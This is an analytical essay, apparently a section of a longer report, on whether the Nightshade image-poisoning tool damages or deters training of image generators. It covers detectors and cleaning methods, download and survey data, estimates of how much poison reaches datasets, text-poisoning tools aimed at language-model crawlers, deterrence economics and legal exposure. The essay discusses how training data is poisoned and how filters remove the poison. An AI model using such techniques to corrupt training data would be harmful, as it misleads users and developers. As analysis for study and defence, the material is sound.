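A trainer who has detected a poisoned image can drop it from the training set. Alternatively, the trainer can try to remove the alteration and train on the cleaned picture. Dropping needs only a yes or no, and the consequence of a false alarm is one lost picture. Cleaning needs an accurate estimate of the alteration at every pixel, since whatever remains may still move the features towards a cat. (Owners have good reason to see these two outcomes very differently.)

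When training a base model, it is usually more sensible to drop altered images than to clean them. A trainer with 600 million images does not need 12,500 particular images of dragons, and cleaning them would add work and risk for very little new data. Cleaning makes more sense when a trainer wants those specific images, for example to fine-tune a model on one artist's work.

LightShed can also clean a picture by subtracting its estimate of the alteration, and Foerster and colleagues report that this effectively removed Nightshade's poison. More general methods do not need a detector. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models, including FLUX and GPT-4o, with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". This removed several kinds of protection, and it worked better than LightShed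 on images protected with Mist. The cleaning still worked when they built their own cleaning model into two protection methods so that the alterations would be designed to withstand it. Their eight case studies covered watermarks, deepfakes, personalised models and imitation of style, so the result is only indirect evidence about an attack on a base model, such as Nightshade.

Running a large image-editing model on every picture in a web-scale dataset would also take far more computation than running a detector. LightShed passes each picture through one network and computes one number, while the diffusion-based editing models in this study remove noise in many steps. A trainer could reduce the computation by running a detector first and cleaning only the pictures it flags.

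### What companies disclose

No developer of a major image generator appears to have published whether it screens training images for Nightshade, or how many such images it has found. As of late 2026, no public test of LightShed or any other Nightshade detector on a web-scale dataset appears to exist either. The developers' silence is hard to interpret, because a company with a good filter has reason to withhold details that would help toolmakers get past it, and a company without one has no reason to disclose that. Wu and colleagues in Chicago found that some developers do not disclose even their training data or captions, which are less sensitive than a poison filter.

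A company that can afford to train a base model could add a filter for poisoned images with modest engineering work, if it thought its data contained enough poison to justify the effort. Pipelines like LAION's already include a neural network, CLIP, and the filter would add another.

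## Use by artists and evidence from deployed models

Whether a trainer needs a filter depends on how many poisoned images are on the web, which nobody seems to know. People usually cite the app's download count instead.

### Downloads

Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, Zhao told VentureBeat. Demand overwhelmed the university's web servers, so the developers added links to copies hosted elsewhere. By January 2025 the total had reached 2.2 million, according to *Mitigating Generative AI's Impact on Artists* (2025) by Jingna Zhang, a photographer who founded Cara, a portfolio site that filters out AI-generated pictures. Downloads therefore averaged 50,000 a day over those first five days and about 5,500 a day for the rest of the year.

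The LightShed project page gives a larger figure of over 8.8 million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade together, crediting a Forbes article from April 2025. By Zhang's figures, Glaze accounts for 6.7 million downloads, about three-quarters of the total for the two tools. Glaze is not designed to poison base models, so most of the 8.8 million downloads are not evidence of how much poison is on the web.

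The download counts are also hard to reconcile. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* describes a talk in which Zhao said that Glaze had five million downloads in its first 21 months, or by about December 2024. Zhang's figure of 6.7 million dates from January 2025. Either Glaze gained 1.7 million downloads in a few weeks, or the two figures were counted differently.

Even an exact download count would not give the number of users. Someone who installs the program on two computers and later updates it has downloaded it at least three times, while others download it and never open it. Zhao told VentureBeat that the team had not looked up where the downloads came from. The same article cites an official figure of 2.67 million artists in the United States. Even with users all over the world, 2.2 million downloads are unlikely to represent close to that many working artists.

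### What artists report

Surveys of artists contain more data on Glaze than on Nightshade. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Of the 169 who had taken some action in response to AI-generated art, 71% used Glaze. That is about 59% of the whole sample, more than the 41% who had heard of robots.txt. The paper mentions Nightshade only as one of the other methods some artists named, and gives no count.

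The 59% figure is probably too high for artists in general. Liu and colleagues recruited through artists' professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on. Zhao and Shan also worked on the study, so Glaze users may have been more likely to hear about it.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional artists and verified the professional status of most of them, for example by looking at portfolios. Among respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The motive for poisoning clearly exists, at least among artists who answer such surveys, but Jiang and colleagues give no figure for the use of Nightshade and write that usage patterns for tools like it "remain understudied".

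The most common practical complaint is about computing power. Zhang's paper, which draws on a discussion with 15 artists and researchers and conversations with dozens more, lists heavy hardware demands and a multi-step set-up as obstacles to using Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools. Cara tried to remove both obstacles by building Glaze into its site in 2023, but so many people used the feature that Cara had to pause it for lack of resources. This is good evidence that artists want protection when it takes one click, and it suggests that many don't get round to using a separate program that can tie up a computer for hours.

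Visible marks seem to put off fewer artists than one might expect. In the Glaze study, Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of 1,156 artists thought the changes were too small to spoil their work's value, and over 88% wanted to use the tool. Those answers concern Glaze, however, and artists who want to use a tool may not end up using it. When Nightshade came out, its developers suggested waiting until they had tested it together with Glaze. Artists who were presumably the keenest users replied, according to Zhao, that they would run both, although this took longer and left more visible marks.

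An artist also has little control over what happens to a picture after uploading it. Liu and colleagues found that over 78% of 1,182 artists' personal websites used one of eight hosting services, with Squarespace and ArtStation each hosting about a fifth. Hosting services commonly shrink and recompress uploads. Even if an artist follows the University of Chicago's advice to resize a picture before running Nightshade, the host may resize it again. None of these surveys measured how much poison is lost this way.

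ArtStation and Carbonmade, which together host about 22% of the sites in the sample, keep crawlers out by giving all automated visitors a test similar to a captcha. This protects the artists but also makes poisoned images on those sites less likely to reach a training set.

Artists may value the tool even if it never damages a model. Scientific American describes a painter, Zakuga, who lost would-be clients to AI-generated images that often resembled her own work and found a bit of comfort in Glaze and Nightshade. That comfort is a good reason to use the tools, so heavy use would not be evidence that Nightshade works.

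### How many poisoned images might be in training data

No published study appears to have counted Nightshade images on the web or in a training set. A detector such as LightShed could in principle count them, although false alarms might outnumber correct detections of something so rare. Owners also have no reason to identify their poisoned images, since the University of Chicago advises against labeling them.

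The table gives a rough calculation of what the download figures could mean. The calculation starts from 2.2 million downloads and uses three guesses about what people did next. It then applies the survival rate of roughly 3% estimated earlier from the LAION filters, and assumes that one poisoned picture in a hundred is tagged "dragon".

| Guess | Downloads that lead to posted images | Images each | Images posted | Images that reach training | Of these, dragons |
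|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100 | 1 | 22,000 | 660 | 7 |
| Middle | 1 in 10 | 10 | 2.2 million | 66,000 | 660 |
| High | 1 in 10 | 100 | 22 million | 660,000 | 6,600 |

An attack on "dragon" in a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic takes about 12,500 images by the 2% rule. The high guess gives about half that number, and the middle guess about a twentieth. Rarer words take fewer images, but fewer people draw the things those words name. The guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the table cannot rule out an effect on a few popular fantasy subjects, but it makes an effect on hundreds of ordinary words look very unlikely.

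It also qualifies the earlier finding that small updates are much easier to poison. If a company updated its model with 100,000 pictures drawn at random from the same web data, only about 110 would be poisoned even under the high guess, and about one of those would be a dragon. The laboratory experiments put 100 poisoned images for a single concept into an update of that size. Outside the laboratory, an update could contain that many only if the company collected its pictures from places where poison was concentrated, such as a fantasy art community whose members nearly all used Nightshade.

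A large rights holder, such as a studio with thousands of stills of one character, could also supply such a concentration without recruiting anyone. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues imagine Disney poisoning its images of Cinderella and report talks with several unnamed companies in creative industries that wanted to use the tool on their own material. No company appears to have announced that it has poisoned its images.

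### The spread to text in 2026

Evidence that poison reaches training data is better for text than for images. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and traced the output of three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. The other two trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages.

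They found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl, the web archive used to build LAION-5B. One page from a maze program called Nepenthes was in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. They could trace these documents because people had disclosed the tools' web addresses on Reddit. Nightshade images are spread across thousands of unrelated sites, so the same method would not find them.

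Others have tried simpler or odder methods. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, note that some fan fiction writers have written sexually explicit stories to spoil training data. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, July 2026) reports on ShieldFont, a free typeface in six weights that its designers intend to pollute unauthorised AI training.

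Poisoning is still a minority tactic, even among people who strongly oppose AI. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 anti-AI actions that Reddit users discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to the dispute over AI, more than half of the actions targeted crawlers or training data, mainly through image cloaking (altering pictures to protect them). Only 4.6% involved data poisoning, or at most about 150 actions. Some uses of Nightshade may have been classified as cloaking, so this figure is not a count of Nightshade users. But download figures and artist surveys show a similar pattern, with Glaze far ahead of Nightshade.

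### Public responses from AI companies

Companies that train image generators have said almost nothing about Nightshade. Zhao told VentureBeat just after the release that the team had not heard from OpenAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or other model makers, and did not expect to.

MIT Technology Review later asked the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for comment. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*, only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson did not discuss data poisoning directly but said the company was always looking for ways to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse".

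80 Level, a trade site for game artists, took this as a sign that the tools work. It is very weak evidence, because a company can object to an attack that has never harmed it, and a press office would promise more robust systems in response to nearly any security question. Google, Meta and LAION appear to have made no public statements about Nightshade. The closest statement from another large company is Microsoft's reply about its captioning service, which concerned a different attack.

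### The search for a damaged model

As of late 2026, there appears to be no documented case of Nightshade damaging a released image generator. A researcher quoted in AIPressRoom's 2023 article *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* had not yet seen poisoning attacks on modern models outside the laboratory, and nothing published since seems to have changed that. In the same article, Zhao said it would take thousands of poisoned images to do real damage to the larger models. His estimate is much closer to the 2% rule than to the figure of 100 images.

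The lack of a case is weaker evidence because damage is hard to see from outside. Most companies keep their training data secret, so an outsider who got a strange picture could not trace it to poisoned images. A company that noticed the fault during testing would restore an earlier version and release nothing. If a filter removed the poison before training, the public would see the same working model as if there had been no poison. Users also expect some bad pictures, especially for rare words.

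How much the silence should count depends on the kind of damage. Let $D$ be the claim that Nightshade has damaged some released model, and $S$ the fact that nobody has reported a case. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(\text{not } D \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid \text{not } D)}$$

If poisoning has not damaged a model, there will almost certainly be no reports of damage. To use invented numbers, someone might start out 20% confident that a released model draws cats when prompted for "dog". Millions of people use these models, so perhaps there is only a 5% chance that such a fault would go unreported. The lack of reports should then reduce that person's confidence to about 1%. If the fault affected an obscure art style instead, the chance of no report might be 90%, and the same starting confidence would fall only to about 18%.

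The public record is decent evidence that no widely used generator has stopped producing correct images for a common word, and very good evidence that none has broken down altogether after release. It provides almost no evidence about minor styles and little-known characters, which are the easiest targets, or about faults that companies fixed before release. It also doesn't show that Nightshade fails when enough poisoned images reach a model, because that may never have happened.

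Nightshade came out in January 2024, so images altered with it cannot have affected the original versions of Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL, which the Chicago researchers had already used in their 2023 experiments. Only models trained on images collected after the release are worth checking for its effects.

Outsiders could check those models without seeing any training data. The app is supposed to shift every picture of a concept towards the same second concept, so a poisoned model should make a consistent mistake, while ordinary errors would be more varied. In the University of Chicago's example, cars would start to look like cows. A researcher could prompt older and newer versions of a generator for a few hundred popular subjects of online art and count how many pictures of each subject resembled the second concept the app had chosen for it. This test would work on both closed and open models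 and would cost little, but nobody appears to have published one.

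## Whether poisoning deters scraping or only raises its cost

The lack of a damaged model does not settle whether Nightshade helps image owners, because a threat can work without being carried out. Nightshade would deter scraping if a company left artists' pictures alone for fear of what they would do to its next model. If the company took the pictures anyway and spent more on filters, tests and repairs, poisoning would only raise the cost of scraping, and the owners would have no say and receive no payment.

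Nightshade's developers hope to deter unauthorised training by making it more expensive. Shan and colleagues call the tool a disincentive and hope it will push companies and owners to negotiate licences. Zhao was more cautious in Scientific American, saying that slower or costlier training could theoretically lead companies to pay for image rights.

### The developers' argument

A company that scrapes the web cannot know in advance how much poison it will collect. If some gets through, the damage may show up only after an expensive training run, and the main remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model. To prevent this, the company has to check hundreds of millions of pictures to find perhaps a few thousand altered ones. Licensed pictures come from known sellers, who want repeat business and so have no reason to sabotage the buyer. These risks make licensing more attractive, even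 if the poison never works.

Shan and colleagues argue that owners gain even when a filter catches the poison, because the trainer then drops the image, which is what the owner wanted. "In some sense, we also win in those cases," Shan told Keegan. This is the best part of the argument, because a company that drops a poisoned image is protecting its own model, whereas an ordinary opt-out depends on the company's goodwill. Shan and colleagues note that larger companies have promised to respect robots.txt but that smaller ones have no incentive to, so a signal that trainers obey out of self-interest would protect owners where robots.txt does not.

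*Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, an article by the British law firm Penningtons, warns that a model trained on poisoned data often has to be retrained rather than patched. It recommends that buyers demand data-integrity warranties and records of where the training data came from. If many buyers did this, a company that trained on unlicensed web images could lose sales even if its model worked perfectly. However, the article is mainly about language models, and it also recommends better data screening.

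### What a trainer would compare

Suppose a trainer wants a set of unlicensed images and knows that some may be poisoned. It can filter them at a cost of $F$, which includes any damage from poison that the filter misses. It can skip the filter and accept an expected damage of $D$, which is the chance of serious harm multiplied by the cost of repairing it. Or it can avoid the images, either by paying $L$ for licensed ones or by doing without at a cost of $W$ in lost quality. Poisoning deters the trainer only if

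$$\min(F, D) > \min(L, W)$$

All the numbers in the table are invented. They assume a licence fee of five cents per image.

| | Large laboratory | Small trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Images wanted | 600 million | 200,000 |
| Filtering ($F$) | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of serious damage | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of repair | $50 million | $10,000 |
| Expected damage ($D$) | $1 million | $500 |
| Licences ($L$) | $30 million | $10,000 |
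| Doing without ($W$) | $100 million | $2,000 |
| **Cheapest way to use the images** | **$200,000 (filter)** | **$500 (accept the risk)** |
| **Cheapest way to avoid them** | **$30 million (license)** | **$2,000 (do without)** |

The large laboratory takes the images and filters them. A stronger poison would not change this, because the laboratory can limit its loss to the $200,000 that the filter costs. Only a poison that no filter could catch could make it lose more, and licences would then be cheaper than scraping only if the chance of serious damage exceeded 60%.

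The small trainer takes the images without filtering them. It would give them up if the chance of damage rose above 20%, because it can use public-domain pictures instead for $2,000. A free, easy-to-run detector might reduce $F$ to $100, and poisoning would then no longer deter the small trainer either.

The $200,000 filtering cost for the large laboratory is a guess, but the true cost is unlikely to be very large. If a detector took a hundredth of a second per picture, 600 million pictures would take about 1,670 hours of processor time, or roughly $3,300 at $2 an hour. Most of the $200,000 would be salaries. A detector that matched LightShed's reported accuracy would also miss very little poison, so the damage from what it missed would add almost nothing to the cost.

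Licensing is expensive in this example because the laboratory has to license everything or nothing. A real laboratory can instead run a detector, drop the few thousand pictures it flags, and keep the rest, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. Poisoning can therefore get particular pictures excluded without changing the laboratory's decision to scrape the web. That may be enough for an owner who only wants to stay out of the training set, but it doesn't help owners who hoped to be paid or artists who don't use the tool.

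### What the owner gets

The owner's result depends on what the trainer does with the picture.

| Trainer's action | Effect on the model | Result for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on it unaware | A small push towards the false association | The company has used the picture without permission, but learned something false from it |
| Detects and drops it | None | The same as an opt-out that the company respected |
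| Cleans it and trains on it | The same as from an ordinary picture | The same as with no protection, after the trouble of altering the picture |

Image owners are not paid in any of these outcomes. To be paid, an owner needs a trainer who wants that particular picture and can neither remove the poison from it nor find a substitute.

The two benefits that the developers promise also require opposite behaviour from owners. An owner who wants trainers to drop a picture should make the alteration easy to detect, or announce it, while one who wants to damage the model should hide it, as the University of Chicago's guide advises. A tool designed only as an opt-out signal would need no poison, but trainers would then have no selfish reason to obey the signal.

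Researchers who have broken the tools worry that artists will expect too much from them. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that Foerster, Sadeghi and the other researchers behind LightShed warn that Glaze and Nightshade cannot reliably stop models from training on artists' work. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* warns that artists who had kept their work offline may start posting it because they feel protected.

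Nightshade's developers could answer that they promised only to make training on a picture unwise, not to prevent it. That is true of their paper, but people can easily miss the distinction. Three academics at Monash University, writing in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), say the two tools produce images that "can't be used as training data". If university researchers sympathetic to the tools can get this wrong, many artists probably do too.

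Artists who mistakenly believe that Nightshade protects against imitation can be harmed, but how much depends on who takes their pictures. A company training a base model will probably drop an image it detects as poisoned, so the artist loses little. The danger is greatest for an artist with a recognisable style who posts new work and relies on Nightshade alone. A false sense of security matters much less for work that is already online. Yacura (2024), in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, suggests that the tools may give artists some peace of mind until regulation improves, and points out that OpenAI's opt-out form only removes images from future datasets.

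### Whether the threat reaches the right companies

Nightshade can deter only trainers who know about it. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the tool before publishing the paper, and OpenAI has since commented publicly on such tools, so the largest companies know it exists. But there is no public example of a model that it has damaged. Companies also cannot easily tell which sites use it, and they have no reason to avoid a site they do not know is poisoned.

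The threat of poisoning has limited credibility among Reddit users who discuss AI. Zhang and colleagues found 63 posts about image cloaking, poisoning or crawler traps in communities that support AI. Fourteen criticised the tools, and six of those questioned whether they worked. One claimed that new image models learn from cloaked pictures without trouble. Another search of pro-AI and mixed communities found 14 posts that reported a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the cloaking failed. Even in communities that oppose AI, 46.1% of the threads announcing new tools also contained scepticism. These threads covered several kinds of tool, and Reddit users do not run the large laboratories. But some of them probably fine-tune open models at home, and they do not seem very worried about poisoning.

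Deterrence also requires that a company can avoid the harm by respecting opt-outs. If its data gets poisoned either way, the poisoning gives it a reason to filter its data but no reason to respect opt-outs. Owners can make this harm avoidable by also telling crawlers to stay out, but many do not. The figures in the survey by Liu and colleagues imply that at least 18% of the artists used Glaze without having heard of robots.txt. If Nightshade users are similar, many poisoned pictures are on sites that don't tell crawlers to stay out.

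Text-poisoning tools can also affect crawlers that check for permission. Zhang and colleagues found that the public feed of Poison Fountain returns generated text for every address, including robots.txt, so a crawler that requests the site's crawling rules receives poison instead. Nepenthes, the maze program, excludes crawlers only from its download directories by default, leaving the maze open to them.

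Paying for images may not protect a company from poisoning. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a Texas Law Review article, notes that host platforms license their users' content to AI firms or train their own models on it. If an artist uploads a Nightshade image to such a platform, a company that paid for a licence receives the poisoned image. Artists may feel this is fair, because the platform sold work they never agreed to sell. But this risk weakens the argument that licensed data is safer, and the company will probably respond by screening licensed images as well.

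### Why one owner has little leverage

Corrupting what a model generates for the word "dog" is a poor way to protect one photographer's pictures of dogs, because a company that leaves out those pictures avoids only a tiny share of the poison. A company worried enough to pay for clean pictures of dogs can buy them from a stock library, and the photographers who poisoned their pictures may get none of the money.

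Poisoning gives an owner more leverage when the prompt word refers mostly to their own work. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could poison "Cinderella" by itself and coordinate with others on "mermaid". A trainer who wants a model to draw Disney's Cinderella cannot buy substitute images elsewhere, so the poison damages the ability the trainer wanted from Disney's images. Automatic captions weaken this effect if the captioning software does not recognise the character. Unlike most freelance painters, a studio can also afford to sue and has licences to sell.

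For common words, owners have to act together, and each of them has a reason to let others do the work. If enough artists poison "dragon" and companies start paying for licences, artists who never installed the program benefit too. Suppose $b$ is what a change of policy would be worth to one artist, $q$ is the chance that this artist's pictures tip the balance, and $c$ is the cost of altering them. A purely self-interested artist takes part only if

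$$q\,b > c$$

An artist with 25 dragon pictures could supply 0.2% of the 12,500 that the 2% rule requires for LAION-Aesthetic. If $q$ were also 0.2%, which is generous, and $b$ were $1,000, the expected gain would be $2. Altering all 25 pictures would take about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics card. On a computer without one, it would take 20 minutes per picture, or more than eight hours in total.

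This calculation leaves out anger and solidarity, which are probably why many people use the tool. Brown Political Review describes the value of Glaze and Nightshade as largely symbolic, a way of uniting artists against a common opponent. It also says disrupting a large model would take millions of poisoned images. That estimate is about right for breaking the whole model but too high for corrupting its response to most single words.

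If a trainer detects an altered picture and drops it from the dataset, its owner benefits whether or not anyone else took part. So owners have a better selfish reason to use Nightshade to opt out of training than to damage models.

Researchers have studied similar tactics under the name of data leverage. *Data Leverage* (2020) sets out a framework for how the public could influence technology companies. It defines a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that a company has less to train on, and its examples include boycotts of Facebook and Uber. It argues that strikes can happen without central leadership, much as hashtag campaigns do, but that a group may have an outsized effect if it targets its strike carefully. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a later paper on collective action, cites Nightshade.

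Poisoning images could harm a model far more than withholding the same number. If the owners of 12,500 dragon pictures withheld them from a collection with 624,000 related images, the model would lose 2% of its examples and probably draw dragons as well as before. If they poisoned the pictures instead and the 2% rule held, the model would fail on most prompts for dragons. But if the trainer detected the poisoned pictures and removed them, the result would be the same as if the owners had withheld them.

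### Harm to other people

If Nightshade worked on a widely used model, its users would be the first to notice, and most of them had no part in scraping. The Monash academics raise this objection to data poisoning in general. People tend to trust AI systems too much, so a damaged model may mislead them instead of driving them away.

The objection is stronger for text than for pictures. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake at once. Zhang and colleagues audited Poison Fountain's output and found that 66.5% of the code samples had faults such as reversed logic or misuse of real programming tools. A user could easily miss these. Poisoned pictures could still mislead people about unfamiliar things. Someone who asks for an ocarina because they don't know what one looks like would not recognise a wrong picture, and rare subjects are the easiest to poison.

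The false alt text used in plain dirty-label poisoning would mislead blind visitors, whose screen readers would tell them that a picture of a cat shows a dog. Shan and colleagues seem to have underestimated this side effect. They write that false alt text should not generally affect ordinary visitors, because browsers display it only when an image fails to load, though it might confuse some search engines. Nightshade avoids misleading blind visitors because its captions stay true.

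Companies could also use the method for their own purposes. Keegan asked Shan about an example from the paper, in which an advertiser teaches a model to draw Teslas when someone asks for luxury cars. Shan compared this to digital rights management, the software locks on films and music, which protects copyright but has also led to many misuses. He accepted that there might be some collateral damage but thought giving artists a way to fight back was worth it. That judgement is reasonable if the tool gives artists real power, but the side effects on other people become harder to justify the less it protects artists.

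Small trainers and open projects may suffer more than the companies that artists are most angry with. In the invented example, filtering costs the large laboratory about 0.03 cents per picture and the small trainer 2.5 cents, or 75 times as much, because both have to pay someone to set the filter up and the small trainer spreads that cost over fewer pictures. The large companies may also hold copies of pictures collected before Nightshade existed, while a newcomer has to collect from today's web, including any poisoned pictures. Poisoning could therefore help companies that scraped early, though only slightly at the present level of use.

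Shan and colleagues would reply that small companies have the least reason to respect opt-outs. That is a fair point about commercial firms, but university groups that publish their image lists give artists a rare chance to find out what is in a training set. A shared detector would reduce the burden on these groups, but it would also make the poison useless against anyone else who downloaded the detector.

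### Whether owners could be breaking the law

Most legal duties about data poisoning fall on AI developers. The Monash academics note that the EU's AI Act requires appropriate measures to prevent and detect it. Such a duty weakens the economic case for poisoning, because a company that must screen its data anyway pays little extra to look for Nightshade.

The legal position of people who poison images is less clear. The Monash academics say that they may face criminal penalties under American or British computer-misuse laws, and that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. But an artist who never signed up for the company's products may not have agreed to any terms.

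In Britain, the obvious law to apply is section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, either intending to impair the operation of a computer or program or being reckless about it. Intent might be easy to prove against someone who runs a tool whose stated purpose is to damage models. The unauthorised act looks much harder to prove. An artist who alters a drawing and posts it on a personal website is changing their own file on a server they are allowed to use, and the trainer decides to copy it and train on it. A prosecutor would have to argue that posting the picture was itself an unauthorised act on the trainer's computer.

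A provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who knowingly transmit code or information and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. A court would have to decide whether an artist "transmits" a picture to a company whose crawler downloads it, and whether a model that draws cats when asked for dogs counts as damage.

A poisoner's legal defence depends on their conduct as well as the tool. Someone who posts altered pictures of their own work has a much better defence than someone who buys expired domains to swap the images in a known dataset, or who uploads thousands of poisoned files to another company's platform. Bick (2024), writing for lawyers, describes AI poisoning as a form of self-help, meaning steps owners take to protect their property without going to court. However, Bick defines it as modifying an AI algorithm,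 which does not describe Nightshade well because the artist modifies only the picture.

European copyright law can make it harder to present poisoning as protection against theft. The EU allows companies to copy publicly available works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the higher regional court in Hamburg held in *Kneschke v. LAION*, a case about a photographer's picture, that software must be able to act on the opt-out in practice, given the technology available at the time. An owner whose opt-out fails this test may be poisoning the training data of a company that copied the picture legally.

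The ruling also affects deterrence. Wolters Kluwer points out that a court cannot supply the shared vocabulary that crawlers would need to follow websites' opt-outs automatically. Without it, a company that wants to respect every opt-out may miss some and collect poisoned pictures from owners who believed they had clearly refused.

### Lawsuits, licences and blocked crawlers

Poisoning is only one of the costs of using unlicensed images. If $J$ is the expected cost of lawsuits and $A$ is the cost of getting past blocks on crawlers, the condition for avoiding these images becomes

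$$A + J + \min(F, D) > \min(L, W)$$

Lawsuits can easily matter more than poison. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that Evox Productions, a car photography company, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its copyrighted photos to train image generators. American copyright law allows damages of at least $750 for each work infringed, if the owner registered it in time. For 100,000 works that would be

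$$100{,}000 \times \$750 = \$75\text{ million}$$

A court might count many photos published together as one work, which would greatly reduce the total. But even a 1% chance of paying $75 million has an expected cost of $750,000. That is more than three times the cost of the large laboratory's filter in the example, and filtering out poison would not reduce this legal risk.

Owners cannot count on winning in court, however. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed an artist's proposed class action accusing Meta of removing copyright information from art used for training, but allowed the artist to file a corrected complaint. Copyright is the main legal issue in the United States because it often overrides other claims against scrapers, and companies can argue in their defense that training is fair use.

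In 2023 Shan, one of Nightshade's developers, told Keegan that OpenAI's new image model refused prompts that named recent artists, and attributed this to lawsuits and related concerns. Public criticism may also have had an effect. After the 2025 dispute over pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, OpenAI announced safeguards against some requests to imitate living artists, according to the University of Cambridge. Both changes restrict what users can generate, and neither is evidence that the company stopped training on anyone's work. No company appears to have made even this kind of change because of poisoning.

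Keegan observed in 2023 that Adobe and Getty were selling image generators with the assurance that they had trained them only on licensed pictures. Some companies can therefore do without scraped images, at least if they already own or manage large picture libraries. But these companies chose licensing before anyone could download Nightshade, so their example does not show that poisoning pushed them to it. Companies without a library have more reason to scrape. The Texas Law Review article argues that AI firms have an incentive to take as much human-made data as possible, as fast as possible, partly because models tend to break down when they train on AI-generated data. This incentive raises $W$ in the formula.

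Crawler blocking has spread much further than poisoning. Zhang and colleagues report that by July 2025, more than one million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. They also cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, a large text dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. In their own search of Common Crawl, they found that some sites had never supplied any poisoned text, and one of those sites blocked AI crawlers.

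Unlike Nightshade, blocking leaves no marks on the pictures, takes no computing time and does not depend on what other artists do. It can also keep a picture out of a dataset, whereas Nightshade acts only after someone has taken the picture. But blocking fails against crawlers that disguise themselves, and it does not cover copies that other people post elsewhere. As more sites block crawlers, the pictures that remain open become more valuable to trainers, who then have more reason to pay for filtering and keep taking them.

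Blocking and poisoning work better together than apart. A scraper that gets past a site's block and takes poisoned pictures faces the cost of evading the block, a greater legal risk because it ignored a clear refusal, and the cost of filtering or damage. A company that respects the block avoids all of these. The small trainer in the example can do without the pictures for $2,000, so another $1,500 in legal and access costs would be enough to deter it. Deterring the large laboratory would take nearly $30 million, almost all of it in legal or access costs, since the laboratory's filter limits what poison can add to $200,000.
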